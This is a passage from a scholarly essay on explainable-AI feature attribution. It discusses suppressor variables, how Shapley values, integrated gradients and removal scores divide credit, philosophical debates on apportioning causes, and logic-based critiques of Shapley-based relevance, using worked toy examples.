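The right-hand side means that the feature and the target are statistically dependent. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Statistical Association Property and argues that people rely on it whenever they use attributions to check a model, make a scientific discovery or decide where to intervene.

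Most popular methods violate the condition. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what more than a dozen methods return when $x_1$ contains the target plus noise and $x_2$ contains only noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

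$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times as large as $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the only informative feature and has the opposite sign. Looking only at the top-ranked features would therefore not exclude the suppressor.

The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value generally give the suppressor a nonzero score if the noise is correlated. So does permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. The methods that give the suppressor exactly zero all use how features and outputs vary together in the data. One is the linear activation pattern, the covariance between a feature and the model's output, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014. In the medical example, this covariance is 1 for the marker and 0 for sex.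 Another is FIRM, which measures how much the average output at each value of a feature varies across those values.

Wilming and colleagues had tested such methods in their 2021 benchmark. For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 artificial images, each 8 by 8 pixels, and trained linear classifiers to tell two classes apart. The signal that distinguished the classes appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right pixels were therefore suppressors, useful only for removing the disturbance from the upper left.

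Each method's score was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen pixel with class information ranks above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5. At the higher signal strengths, LIME and two permutation methods stayed near 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, while the activation pattern, FIRM and two extensions of the pattern to neural networks came close to 1 at the highest strength. The permutation methods and relevance propagation gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which had only signal, than to the upper right, which had only disturbance.

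The benchmark defines correct answers by the condition itself, so methods that measure covariance have an advantage by design. The results show that the other methods measure something else, but not whether they measure it well. The best-scoring methods also have a weakness as explanations of single predictions. For one image, the two neural-network methods produced maps that closely matched their maps for the whole dataset but barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the overall statistics of the training data dominate these maps. They also say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

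Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) later extended the approach to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They start from a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as LIME's, and transform its weights to reduce the scores of suppressors. They report that this consistently beat other methods on the XAI-TRIS benchmark. They call suppressors' scores false positives, but also write that suppressors can influence a model's predictions.

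### The reply that the model depends on the feature

Suppose a clerk enters an ill woman's sex as male. Her marker is still 0, so the output changes from 1 to −1 and the model classifies her as healthy. The sex entry is therefore a direct cause of the output under Woodward's definition, which Baron applied to models. If the clerk shuffled the column of sex entries at random, the model would misdiagnose a quarter of the patients. Someone deciding which entries to double-check would miss all this if sex received a score of zero.

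Haufe and colleagues discuss almost the same example, with the signs reversed, and write that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. That is true of interventions in the world. If the woman had been a man with the same illness, the marker would have been 2 instead of 0, and the output would still have been 1. Sex affects the output through both the marker and the sex entry, and the two effects cancel. The clerk changes only the entry, so the marker stays the same and the output changes. In the bank example, changing the form and changing the person likewise gave different answers about education, both of them true.

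Haufe and colleagues point out that the same cancellation makes it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The medical model diagnoses the disease equally often in men and women, and can do so only because it takes sex into account. Suppose an auditor sees the nonzero scores for sex, suspects discrimination and has the entry removed. The model then cannot distinguish healthy men from ill women, who all have a marker of 0, so it must either miss every ill woman or give every healthy man a false alarm. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that in hiring, a nonzero weight on a protected attribute may mean either that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features.

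### Two things an attribution can explain

The two sides are explaining different things. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of explainable AI. The narrow sense covers only explanations of the AI system itself, while the broad sense also covers explanations of the part of reality behind the data, including whatever makes the model's predictions succeed. They think many methods, including LIME and Shapley values, can serve either purpose. Whether a score is a mistake therefore depends on which purpose someone has in mind, as four readings of the medical example show.

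| Score for an ill woman's sex | What someone takes it to mean | About | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (interventional) | Replacing her sex entry with a random patient's would lower the output by 1 on average | Model | Yes |
| 1 (interventional) | Women have the disease more often than men | World | No |
| 0 (activation pattern) | Sex is not correlated with the disease | World | Yes |
| 0 (activation pattern) | The model ignores her sex entry | Model | No |

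If the model is what is being explained, an attribution is wrong when it misstates how the output depends on the inputs. The activation pattern can be wrong in both directions. Here it assigns zero to sex, although the model uses sex. In the hiring example, it assigns lifting ability a covariance of 0.05 with the output of the model that hires all the men, although that model does not use lifting ability.

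Someone who takes a feature's score to explain the world may infer a connection between the feature and the disease that does not exist. Wilming and colleagues imagine a clinician who sees that sex influences the model and concludes that it is correlated with the disease, or even causes it. They also warn that a doctor who knows a feature is unrelated to the disease may see its high score and stop trusting an accurate model. A patient might even change a suppressor that can be changed, hoping to recover, but this could improve only the model's output.

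No method that examines only the model can prevent this. In a second clinic, the marker could have the same normal level in both sexes and women could really be at higher risk, while the model still calculates its risk score as marker minus sex. A woman with a marker of 0 would get the same interventional scores in both clinics if the averages are the same, although her sex is a sign of disease only in the second. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same model weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine independent pieces of evidence in another. They are right that such scores cannot support a claim about the disease unless someone also knows how the features are related in the data.

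The scores may still be right for some purposes. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that no single explanation can serve a regulator looking for discrimination, a physician looking for biological relevance and a developer trying to remove unused features. The developer needs a list of everything the model uses, including suppressors. The Statistical Association Property would be harmful for that purpose, so it can't be a general condition for a correct attribution.

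Haufe and colleagues have a stronger complaint about how researchers present these methods. They argue that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the method itself defines the problem it solves. Yet the inventors suggested that a doctor who saw LIME highlight a patient's sneezing and headache could judge whether to trust a prediction of flu. The doctor can only do that by comparing the highlighted symptoms with medical knowledge about flu. This invites the assumption that highlighted features carry information about the disease, which is false for suppressors. Someone who recommends a method for this use can't defend a misleading score by saying that it only describes the model.

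Wilming and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which the explanation keeps only the features that the model uses and that are associated with the target in the data. In the medical example, that leaves the marker. The shorter list would keep the clinician from drawing a false inference about sex, but it would no longer help anyone notice the clerk's mistake. The condition also applies to one feature at a time, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the information about a target may lie entirely in how features combine.

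### Testing a claim about the world

Boge and Mosig accept that one phenomenon can have several explanations, but they do not accept every explanation that an attribution suggests. It must make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, especially if it concerns the world. They adopt a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains new evidence $E$, where all probabilities take the earlier evidence into account:

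$$\mathcal{E}(E, H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}$$

The measure runs from −1, when $H$ would fully explain the absence of $E$, to 1, when $H$ fully explains $E$. In a good test of two rival hypotheses, one would explain the presence of the evidence and the other would explain its absence.

In the medical example, sex could get a nonzero score because women have the disease more often, or because the disease is equally common in both sexes and the model uses sex only to correct the marker. A survey of disease rates can decide between these hypotheses. Suppose a researcher thinks both equally likely, and the survey has a 95% chance of finding equal rates if they are equal and a 5% chance if they aren't. If it finds equal rates, the correction hypothesis has an explanatory power of (0.95 − 0.05)/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the other has −0.9. Recalculating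 the scores with LIME would not help, because the score for sex would be nonzero under either hypothesis.

Boge and Mosig's best example of an attribution that led to knowledge about the world comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two particular proteins from compounds that act on only one of them. In several cases, the Shapley values highlighted a part of the molecule identical to caffeine, which suggested that this part causes the double effect. A literature search found a 2008 study in which a different group of caffeine derivatives acted on both proteins. Boge and Mosig conclude that no other reasonable explanation remains.

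That claim is too strong. A few compounds in the data contained caffeine but acted on only one protein, and the models misclassified almost all of them. The errors are good evidence that the models relied on caffeine, but the compounds show that caffeine alone does not make a compound act on both proteins. The literature search also lacked a comparison with similar compounds without caffeine, which Boge and Mosig propose as a further test. The attribution supplied a promising hypothesis, and most of the support for it came from chemistry.

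In another of their cases, the thing explained is the model. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in images of tissue and produced maps of the regions that mattered most to its output. To check that the network had learned to find tumours rather than, say, bright pixels, they stained the tissue and found that the stained tumour regions were consistent with the maps. A suppressor could make this kind of test misleading, though. If a network used healthy tissue at the edge of an image to correct for lighting, an accurate map would highlight that tissue and appear to fail the test. Intervening on the network's input, as the clerk did by accident, would test the map without this problem.

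### Reality as the only target

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is a search for causes and that "the target is reality itself". He thinks researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the causal model of the system they study, not because there is no correct explanation. He defines a causal model as a system of equations like Miller's structural models, together with the distribution of whatever the equations leave out.

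He sorts the questions people ask into six kinds, about the data, the workings of a model and its individual decisions, and offers two theorems. By the first, someone who has the true causal model can answer all six kinds correctly. By the second, someone whose causal model differs from the true one will get at least one kind wrong. The second theorem relies on the assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six kinds, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It also concerns the six kinds together, so it doesn't show that each question requires the true causal model. To find out what the clerk's mistake would do, for example, one only has to run the medical model with the wrong entry.

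The medical example is hard to reconcile with Karimi's account of the disagreement, because the causes in the example are fully known. People can still disagree about whether sex should get a score, because the causal model gives two true answers, one for a changed entry and one for a different person. Even the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which account for the effect of sex on the marker, give an ill woman's sex a score of 0.5.

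Karimi's scheme allows both answers. He uses a causal model of the world to answer questions about the environment, such as why most successful applicants are men, and a causal model of the AI system to answer questions about feature weights. He also says that people can seldom reach the ideal of complete causal knowledge, and that explanations based on correlations may be enough for detecting patterns or biases. His argument is most persuasive for the clinician, who could interpret the score for sex correctly if she knew that sex affects the marker but not the disease, and who could not learn this from the score.

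## Features that act only together, and how credit is divided between them

So far, conflicting attributions have differed in their reference, the output they explained, their treatment of absent features, or whether they described the model or the world. Methods can also disagree when all of these are the same. Take a model that calculates the volume of a stone block with square ends from its length $x_1$ and the side of its end $x_2$, both in metres:

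$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$$

The block to be explained is a cube with 1-metre sides, so the output is 1 cubic metre. At the reference, (0, 0), the output is 0.

The Shapley value averages what each feature adds to the volume over the two possible orders of switching the features from 0 to 1. If the length is switched first, the volume stays at 0 because the block still has no thickness, and the side then adds the whole cubic metre. In the other order, the length adds it. Each feature adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so each gets 1/2.

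Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), on which both features equal $\alpha$. The slopes are $x_2^2$ for the length and $2x_1x_2$ for the side, which gives

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac13, \qquad \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac23$$

A third method removes one feature at a time, as erasure did for words. Setting the length to 0 reduces the volume by 1, and so does setting the side to 0. Each feature gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2.

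Sarpong and Commey use a similar example, $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), to show that attributions can disagree without error. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 1/2 to each feature, so Sarpong and Commey have to change the reference to make the methods disagree. Squaring one of the factors makes them disagree even with a reference of zero.

All three calculations for the block are correct, and they use the same volumes for all possible blocks, so no what-if question about a single input can distinguish between them. In the hiring example, one could change an applicant's lifting ability and see that the first model's output stayed the same. No similar test would show whether the length should get a credit of 1/2 or 1/3.

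Each pair of scores reflects a fact about the model. The removal scores show that the whole volume depends on each feature. The Shapley values are equal because neither feature produces any volume while the other is at zero. The 1 to 2 ratio in integrated gradients matches the volume's sensitivity near the cube, where making the block 1% longer adds 1% to its volume and making its sides 1% wider adds about 2%. All of these facts can be stated without dividing the cubic metre between the features.

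### Bricks and mortar

Long before machine learning, people asked how much of a person's height is due to genes and how much to environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that if causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much each contributed to a single event. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid. But if one of them only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would be a senseless way to work out each man's share.

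Each feature of the rent model has the same effect whatever the value of the other, as with the two bricklayers, so all three methods agree once someone has chosen the reference. The length and side of the block are like the bricks and the mortar, because the effect of each depends on the other.

Biologists often avoid Lewontin's problem by explaining how an individual differs from the average. The analysis of variance, the statistical method that he criticised, divides this difference into parts:

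$$Y - m = (G - m) + (E - m) + GE + e$$

Here $Y$ is the individual's height, $m$ is the average height in the population, $G$ is the average for people with the same genes, and $E$ is the average for people in the same environment. $GE$ is the interaction, the part that the two averages together don't explain, and $e$ is random error. Lewontin objected that this analysis replaces the original question with a different one. He also pointed out that its answer depends on which genes and environments are common, even if the way they produce height stays the same.

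Attribution methods that satisfy completeness make a similar substitution, because they divide the difference from a reference output. This does not help with the block. Relative to (0, 0), neither the length nor the side has any effect alone, so the entire cubic metre is interaction. The analysis of variance would at least include the interaction as a separate term. These methods give only one score per feature, so they have to divide the interaction between the features. The Shapley value splits it equally, while integrated gradients gives one third to the length and two thirds to the side.

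Lewontin thought biologists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcomes for every combination of genes and environment. The equivalent for a model is the function it computes, which is the same for all three methods.

### Causes that can each be responsible for everything

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because separate laws determine the gravitational and electrical forces. Genes and environment have no such separate effects. Sober concludes that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility.

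Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, rejects that conclusion and proposes one measure for both kinds of case. A cause's efficacy is the size of the effect when the cause is present minus its size when some baseline replaces it, with background conditions held appropriately constant. In his example, a corn plant of an expensive strain grows to 145 cm with the best of three fertilisers. It would not have grown at all in interstellar space, so its environment has an efficacy of 145 cm. It would also not have grown with no genes, or with genes that produce no growth, so its genes have an efficacy of 145 cm.

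Northcott considers the objection that each cause should get only half. He answers that the efficacy of both together is also 145 cm, so no calculation gives more than the total effect. So he accepts the removal scores and gives up completeness. This is consistent, because two true claims about what would have happened without a cause don't have to add up to any particular total.

His other calculations show when shares do make sense. The best fertiliser adds 45 cm to this plant's height compared with the average of the other two fertilisers, and the expensive strain adds 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains. Together these make 52.5 cm, which is exactly the difference between this plant's 145 cm and the 92.5 cm average for the four combinations of the other strains and fertilisers. The two effects add up because, in Northcott's invented figures, a better strain adds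 the same number of centimetres with every fertiliser. This plant's advantage over that average can therefore be divided into definite shares, although its total height cannot.

Northcott (2013), in *Degree of explanation*, later used contrastive theories to define how far a cause explains an effect, because a cause's importance depends on what one wants explained. The corn plant example supports this point. For some contrasts, however, specifying the contrast doesn't determine how credit is divided. The methods disagree about the block even though they all explain why its volume is 1 rather than 0 and use the same reference.

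### The appeal to axioms

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the choice of division is not arbitrary, because only one division satisfies a set of reasonable axioms. These include completeness, the dummy axiom, symmetry and additivity. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never adds anything, and symmetry gives equal scores to interchangeable features. Additivity requires a feature's score in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its scores in each.

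Sarpong and Commey outline why only one solution satisfies these axioms. Any game can be written as a weighted sum of simple games, where the value of a simple game equals 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, the dummy axiom gives nothing to features outside the group, and symmetry and completeness give its members equal shares. Additivity then determines the scores in every other game. The block is already a simple game with a group of two, so symmetry and completeness are enough to give each feature 1/2.

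The symmetry axiom applies to the game, which contains only the four outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The two features are interchangeable in the game but not in the model, where doubling the length doubles the volume and doubling the side quadruples it. Integrated gradients has its own symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores only if the two features are interchangeable in the function, so it can give the side a higher score.

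Integrated gradients also has its own uniqueness results. Sarpong and Commey report that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived it from a list of axioms in 2017, and that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn gave three more derivations in 2025. Its formula is the same as that of the Aumann–Shapley value, which economists use to share costs, so both divisions appear in game theory. Each is the only method of its kind that satisfies its own axioms, but one gives the length 1/2 and the other 1/3, and the axioms can't be used to choose between the two lists.

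Sarpong and Commey add that the derivations of integrated gradients fix the path in advance. The path makes a large difference here. If the length grows as $\alpha$ and the side as $\alpha^k$, the length's score is

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{2k}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{2k+1}$$

The straight line has $k = 1$ and gives a score of 1/3. With $k = 2$ the score is 1/5, and with $k = 1/2$ it is 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. By choosing $k$, one can give the length any share between 0 and 1 and still satisfy completeness.

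Kumar and colleagues question additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their list. Without it, one could, for example, give nothing to features that never add anything and divide the total equally among the rest. In the rent example, with the central flat as the reference, floor area and distance would then get 40 euros each instead of +200 and −120. Kumar and colleagues accept that such scores would be useless, so additivity is well justified for models that are sums.

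They argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for models that are products. If the features are independent and have mean zero, every factor gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, if the factors are 10, 1 and 0.1, each gets 1/3. These scores correctly reflect that the expected output stays at zero until all three factors are known, but they give no other information about the factors. So even though additivity works well for sums, that is no reason to trust the shares it produces for products.

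Completeness is the axiom that matters most for a block of features that act only together, and Northcott's measure does not require it. Completeness presupposes that the total can be divided among the features, so it can't also be evidence that such a division is possible.

### How many features there are

Shares also depend on which measurements of the block the model receives. The model could receive the area of the end instead of its side, and multiply it by the length. It could also receive the width and depth of the end separately, and multiply all three numbers. All three versions give the same volume for any block with square ends. The table shows the score for length in each version, with a reference of zero. It includes the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, which gives equal weight to every set of other features that may already be present.

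| Method | Length and side | Length and area | Length, width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the side into two columns lowers the Shapley value of the length from 1/2 to 1/3, because three features must now all be present. Similarly, if a bricklayer and a man who mixes mortar share credit equally, and the mixer is replaced by one man who fetches the water and another who stirs, the bricklayer's share falls from a half to a third even though his work is the same.

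Integrated gradients has the opposite weakness. Splitting the side into width and depth makes no difference, because their slopes add up to the old slope for the side, but replacing the side with the area raises the length's score from 1/3 to 1/2. Halfway along the straight line, the side is half its final value, so the area is a quarter of its final value. If the model receives the area directly, the area is half its final value at that point. This replacement doesn't affect the Shapley value, which uses only the end points.

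Removal gives the length a credit of 1 in every version. It measures how much the volume would fall if the length were zero, which doesn't depend on how one describes the end of the block.

Adding a column can also raise the share of the other features. Kumar and colleagues work out what happens to conditional Shapley values when a feature $C$ always has the same value as $B$. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features $A$ and $B$, each of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0, so each gets 1/2. With $C$ included, learning either $B$ or $C$ reveals the second factor. The scores become

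$$\phi_A = \frac23, \qquad \phi_B = \phi_C = \frac16$$

because $A$ completes the information in four of the six orders, and $B$ and $C$ in one each. Even the combined score of $B$ and its copy is only 1/3, less than $B$ had before. The model's outputs for actual cases are the same throughout.

Kumar and colleagues point out that this could lead two auditors of the same function to report different figures. If $B$ is a sensitive feature such as race, and $C$ is an innocent-looking one that always matches it, one auditor in this example would give race a score of 1/2 and the other 1/6, depending only on whether they had listed $C$.

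One proposed remedy is to add causes before their effects, as asymmetric Shapley values do. If $B$ is known to cause $C$, then $C$ gets zero. But $A$ and $B$ do not generally get back the scores they had without $C$, although Kumar and colleagues write that they do. $B$ comes before $C$ in three orders, and $A$ comes after $B$ in two of those. If the three orders count equally, $A$ still gets 2/3 and $B$ gets 1/3. To restore the original scores, one would also have to add $C$ after $A$, which the causal relationships do not require.

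### Whether interventionism can choose the features

Woodward's theory of causes doesn't determine the right list of features. It allows almost any list, since a variable only needs at least two possible values. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this openness leaves interventionism without a good way to choose how detailed an explanation should be. For example, the basic theory lets us explain a car crash either by the car's exact speed, 50 miles per hour rather than 20, or by the fact that it was going faster than 30.

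Her argument concerns coarser and finer descriptions of one cause, and she sets aside comparisons between distinct causes. Her example of distinct causes is a crash that either a dry road or a calm driver would have prevented. This example has the same structure as the block, and interventionism counts both the wet road and the driver's anger as causes without giving either a share of the credit.

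Franklin-Hall's definition of distinct variables helps a little. Two variables are distinct if no logical or metaphysical tie prevents any combination of their values. Width and depth pass this test, because a block can be wider than it is deep even if none in the data is. The side of a square and its area fail it, so a list of variables should not include both. But the definition doesn't settle which of them to include, or whether to treat the end of the block as one feature or two.

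Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies to Franklin-Hall that interventionism does favour moderately abstract explanations, because they are best at identifying interventions that would have changed the outcome. Even if he is right, this gives no reason to use the side rather than the area. Each can be calculated from the other, so the two descriptions identify the same interventions. Yet integrated gradients gives the length a different score depending on which description is used.

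### A question with a failed presupposition

The claim that the length is responsible for half of the volume could be false, express a convention, or answer a question that does not arise. The last description fits best when the claim stands alone, because asking how much of the volume is due to the length presupposes that the volume consists of one part due to the length and another due to the side. The block's volume does not consist of such parts, although the difference in rent between two flats does. In van Fraassen's terms, a presupposition of the question is false, so neither 1/2 nor 1/3 is a true answer. By contrast, the question of whether lifting ability influenced the hiring model's output had a definite answer.

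The Shapley value of 1/2 still describes the model correctly if it is read as the average of two steps. Kumar and colleagues suggest that each step can be read as a separate contrastive explanation. Changing the length from 0 to 1 adds nothing to the volume if the side is 0 and adds a cubic metre if the side is 1. Both are correct answers to what-if questions. Their average is half a cubic metre, but the change in length doesn't add that amount in either case.

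A share can also be a convention. Suppose one partner in a business owns a machine and the other is the only person who can operate it. They may agree to split the profit equally without believing that each earned a particular half. Equal treatment is a good reason for this agreement because both partners have a claim to fairness. A feature such as the length of a block has no such claim, so the rule for dividing credit between features needs some other justification, such as how someone will use the scores.

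A score can be wrong once the convention is fixed. If an analyst has chosen Shapley values, the reference, and two columns for length and side, the correct score for length is 1/2, and reporting 1/3 is a mistake. It is also a mistake to conclude that length matters less in a second model because its score there is 1/3, if the models differ only in that the second receives width and depth separately.

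One alternative is to report joint effects separately. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, which scores groups of features as well as single ones. If it includes pairs, the length and the side each get 0 and the pair gets 1, so the cubic metre doesn't have to be divided between them. But if width and depth are in separate columns and the index is limited to pairs, the three-way effect is split among three pairs, which each get 1/3. Including larger groups avoids this, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features, and the loan model's five features already form 31.

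A simpler check is to report how much a feature adds when it is switched first and when it is switched last. The two figures are the same for floor area in the rent model, but they are 0 and 1 for the length of the block, so any single score between them reflects the rule for dividing credit as well as the model.

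## A nonzero score for a feature that could not have changed the decision

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant owns a house or has a guarantor, and refuses it otherwise. Let $x_1 = 1$ for a house, $x_2 = 1$ for a guarantor and $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$, where an output of 1 means approval. One applicant owns a house and has no guarantor, so her input is (1, 0) and the model approves her loan. Finding a guarantor would not change the decision, because the house is enough for approval. Yet with all four possible inputs as equally weighted references, the Shapley values are 0.375 for the house and −0.125 for the guarantor.

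The guarantor entry decides the outcome for anyone without a house, so the model does use it, unlike lifting ability in the first hiring model. The two features are independent here, so conditional and interventional Shapley values are the same. Calculating the scores against each reference separately and then averaging them shows where the −0.125 comes from.

| Reference (house, guarantor) | Output | Score for house | Score for guarantor |
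|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

The guarantor's score comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 1), an applicant who has a guarantor but no house. Removing the guarantor first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and adding the house then restores it to 1. In the other order, neither step changes the output. The guarantor therefore gets the average of −1 and 0, which is −1/2.

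The model also approves the applicant at (0, 1), so we can't ask why it approved one and not the other, as with the two flats at the same rent. Someone who wants to know why this applicant succeeded where another failed should compare this applicant only with (0, 0), the one refused applicant, which gives scores of 1 and 0.

Using only references with a different output doesn't always remove such scores. Suppose $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1, and when $x_1 = 0$ the output is 1 if exactly one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. At (1, 0, 0), changing $x_2$ and $x_3$ in any way leaves the output at 1. Against the reference (0, 1, 1), whose output is 0, $x_2$ and $x_3$ still get a score of 1/6 each.

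### Relevance as membership in a minimal guarantee

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their colleagues, who study explanations with formal logic, think such scores refute Shapley-based explanation. They first argued this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

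The argument depends on a definition of relevance, which Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, take from research on logical abduction. A set of features $S$ guarantees the output for $x$ if every possible input $z$ with the same values for those features gets the same output:

$$\forall z:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} z_i = x_i\Big) \rightarrow f(z) = f(x)$$

If no smaller subset of $S$ does this, $S$ is an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. For the homeowner, the only abductive explanation is the house, so the guarantor is irrelevant.

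One can also define relevance by what would change the decision. In this sense, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they took other values. A feature belongs to some abductive explanation if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. An irrelevant feature therefore never needs to change to get a different decision.

Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a decision tree with four features. It outputs 1 if and only if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and the other three features guarantee this whatever the value of $x_1$, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, the largest in absolute value, while the other three get −0.12 each. The score is positive because an output of 1 requires $x_1 = 0$, so fixing $x_1$ at 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to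 3/8, even though the actual output here is 0.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, each with 16 possible inputs. The first column of figures is theirs, and the second divides their count of cases by the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
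| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The rankings ignore the sign of the scores. Nonzero scores for irrelevant features are normal, but seriously wrong rankings are much rarer. The count gives all functions equal weight, although most don't resemble any model that someone would train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with misleading rankings exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice.

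Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked at less artificial models. In two published decision trees, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs and 82 of 486. They also built five decision diagrams, a related kind of model, from public datasets, and there it happened for 11.5% to 33.3% of inputs. These figures assume that every possible input is equally likely, which is rarely true of patients or applicants.

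A case from one of the trees, which is medical, closely resembles the loan. Petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, are enough by themselves to guarantee an output of 1. A patient over five years old has none but still gets a 1, because being over five together with either living in a rural area or not vomiting guarantees it. Petechiae are therefore irrelevant to this patient's output, although their absence makes a 1 less likely in general. Their absence still gets a score of −0.143, while place of residence and vomiting, which are both relevant, get only 0.045 each.

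### A score of zero for the only relevant feature

The reverse error is more serious. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, describe a family of models with two yes-or-no features, one of which gives these outputs:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), the output is 1. Changing $x_1$ alone would raise it to 1.5, while changing $x_2$ alone would not change it. With all four possible inputs as equally weighted references, the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

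The zero for $x_1$ is an average of scores that cancel, as it was for the hour of the day in the bike-rental model. The score is 0.5 against the reference (0, 0), −0.5 against (0, 1) and zero against the other two. The average is correct, but ranking the features by it will reverse the order of their effects on this output.

### A cause in general and a cause on this occasion

Woodward distinguishes what causes an outcome in general from what caused it on a particular occasion. By his definition of a direct cause, the guarantor entry is a cause of the loan model's output, because changing it changes the output when the house entry is fixed at 0. To find out whether it was a cause this time, one first changes it with the house entry at its actual value of 1. The output stays the same, so the lack of a guarantor did not cause this approval.

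Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation deals with particular occasions in more detail. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, apply an early version of Halpern's definition to models. A set of feature values is an actual cause of an output if it meets three conditions:

1. The features had those values and the output occurred.
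2. For some setting of the other features, keeping those values gives the same output and changing them gives a different one.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If the second condition holds even with all the other features left as they were, the set is a but-for cause.

The homeowner's house is a but-for cause of her approval. Her lack of a guarantor isn't an actual cause of any kind, because having a guarantor always leads to approval. In the four-feature tree, $x_1 = 0$ isn't an actual cause either, because changing it to 1 would always give an output of 0.

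Asking only whether a single change would have altered the decision is too strict, though. If an applicant has both a house and a guarantor, removing either one leaves the loan approved, so neither is a but-for cause. Both are actual causes, because each would have made the difference without the other. Both are also logically relevant, since each guarantees approval. A nonzero score for the guarantor would therefore be reasonable, even though removing the guarantor alone would not have changed the decision.

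A feature can be an actual cause of a decision without being relevant to it. Suppose the bank accepts a guarantor only if the guarantor has an income, and an applicant owns a house but has a guarantor with no income. The guarantor is irrelevant, because no minimal guarantee includes a guarantor without an income. By the definition above, however, having a guarantor is an actual cause, because it would make the difference if the applicant had no house and the guarantor had an income. With all inputs equally likely, its Shapley value is 1/24. Whether it is wrong to treat the guarantor as a cause because of even this small score depends on which imaginary circumstances a theory of actual causation allows. Halpern's later definitions are stricter about which ones count.

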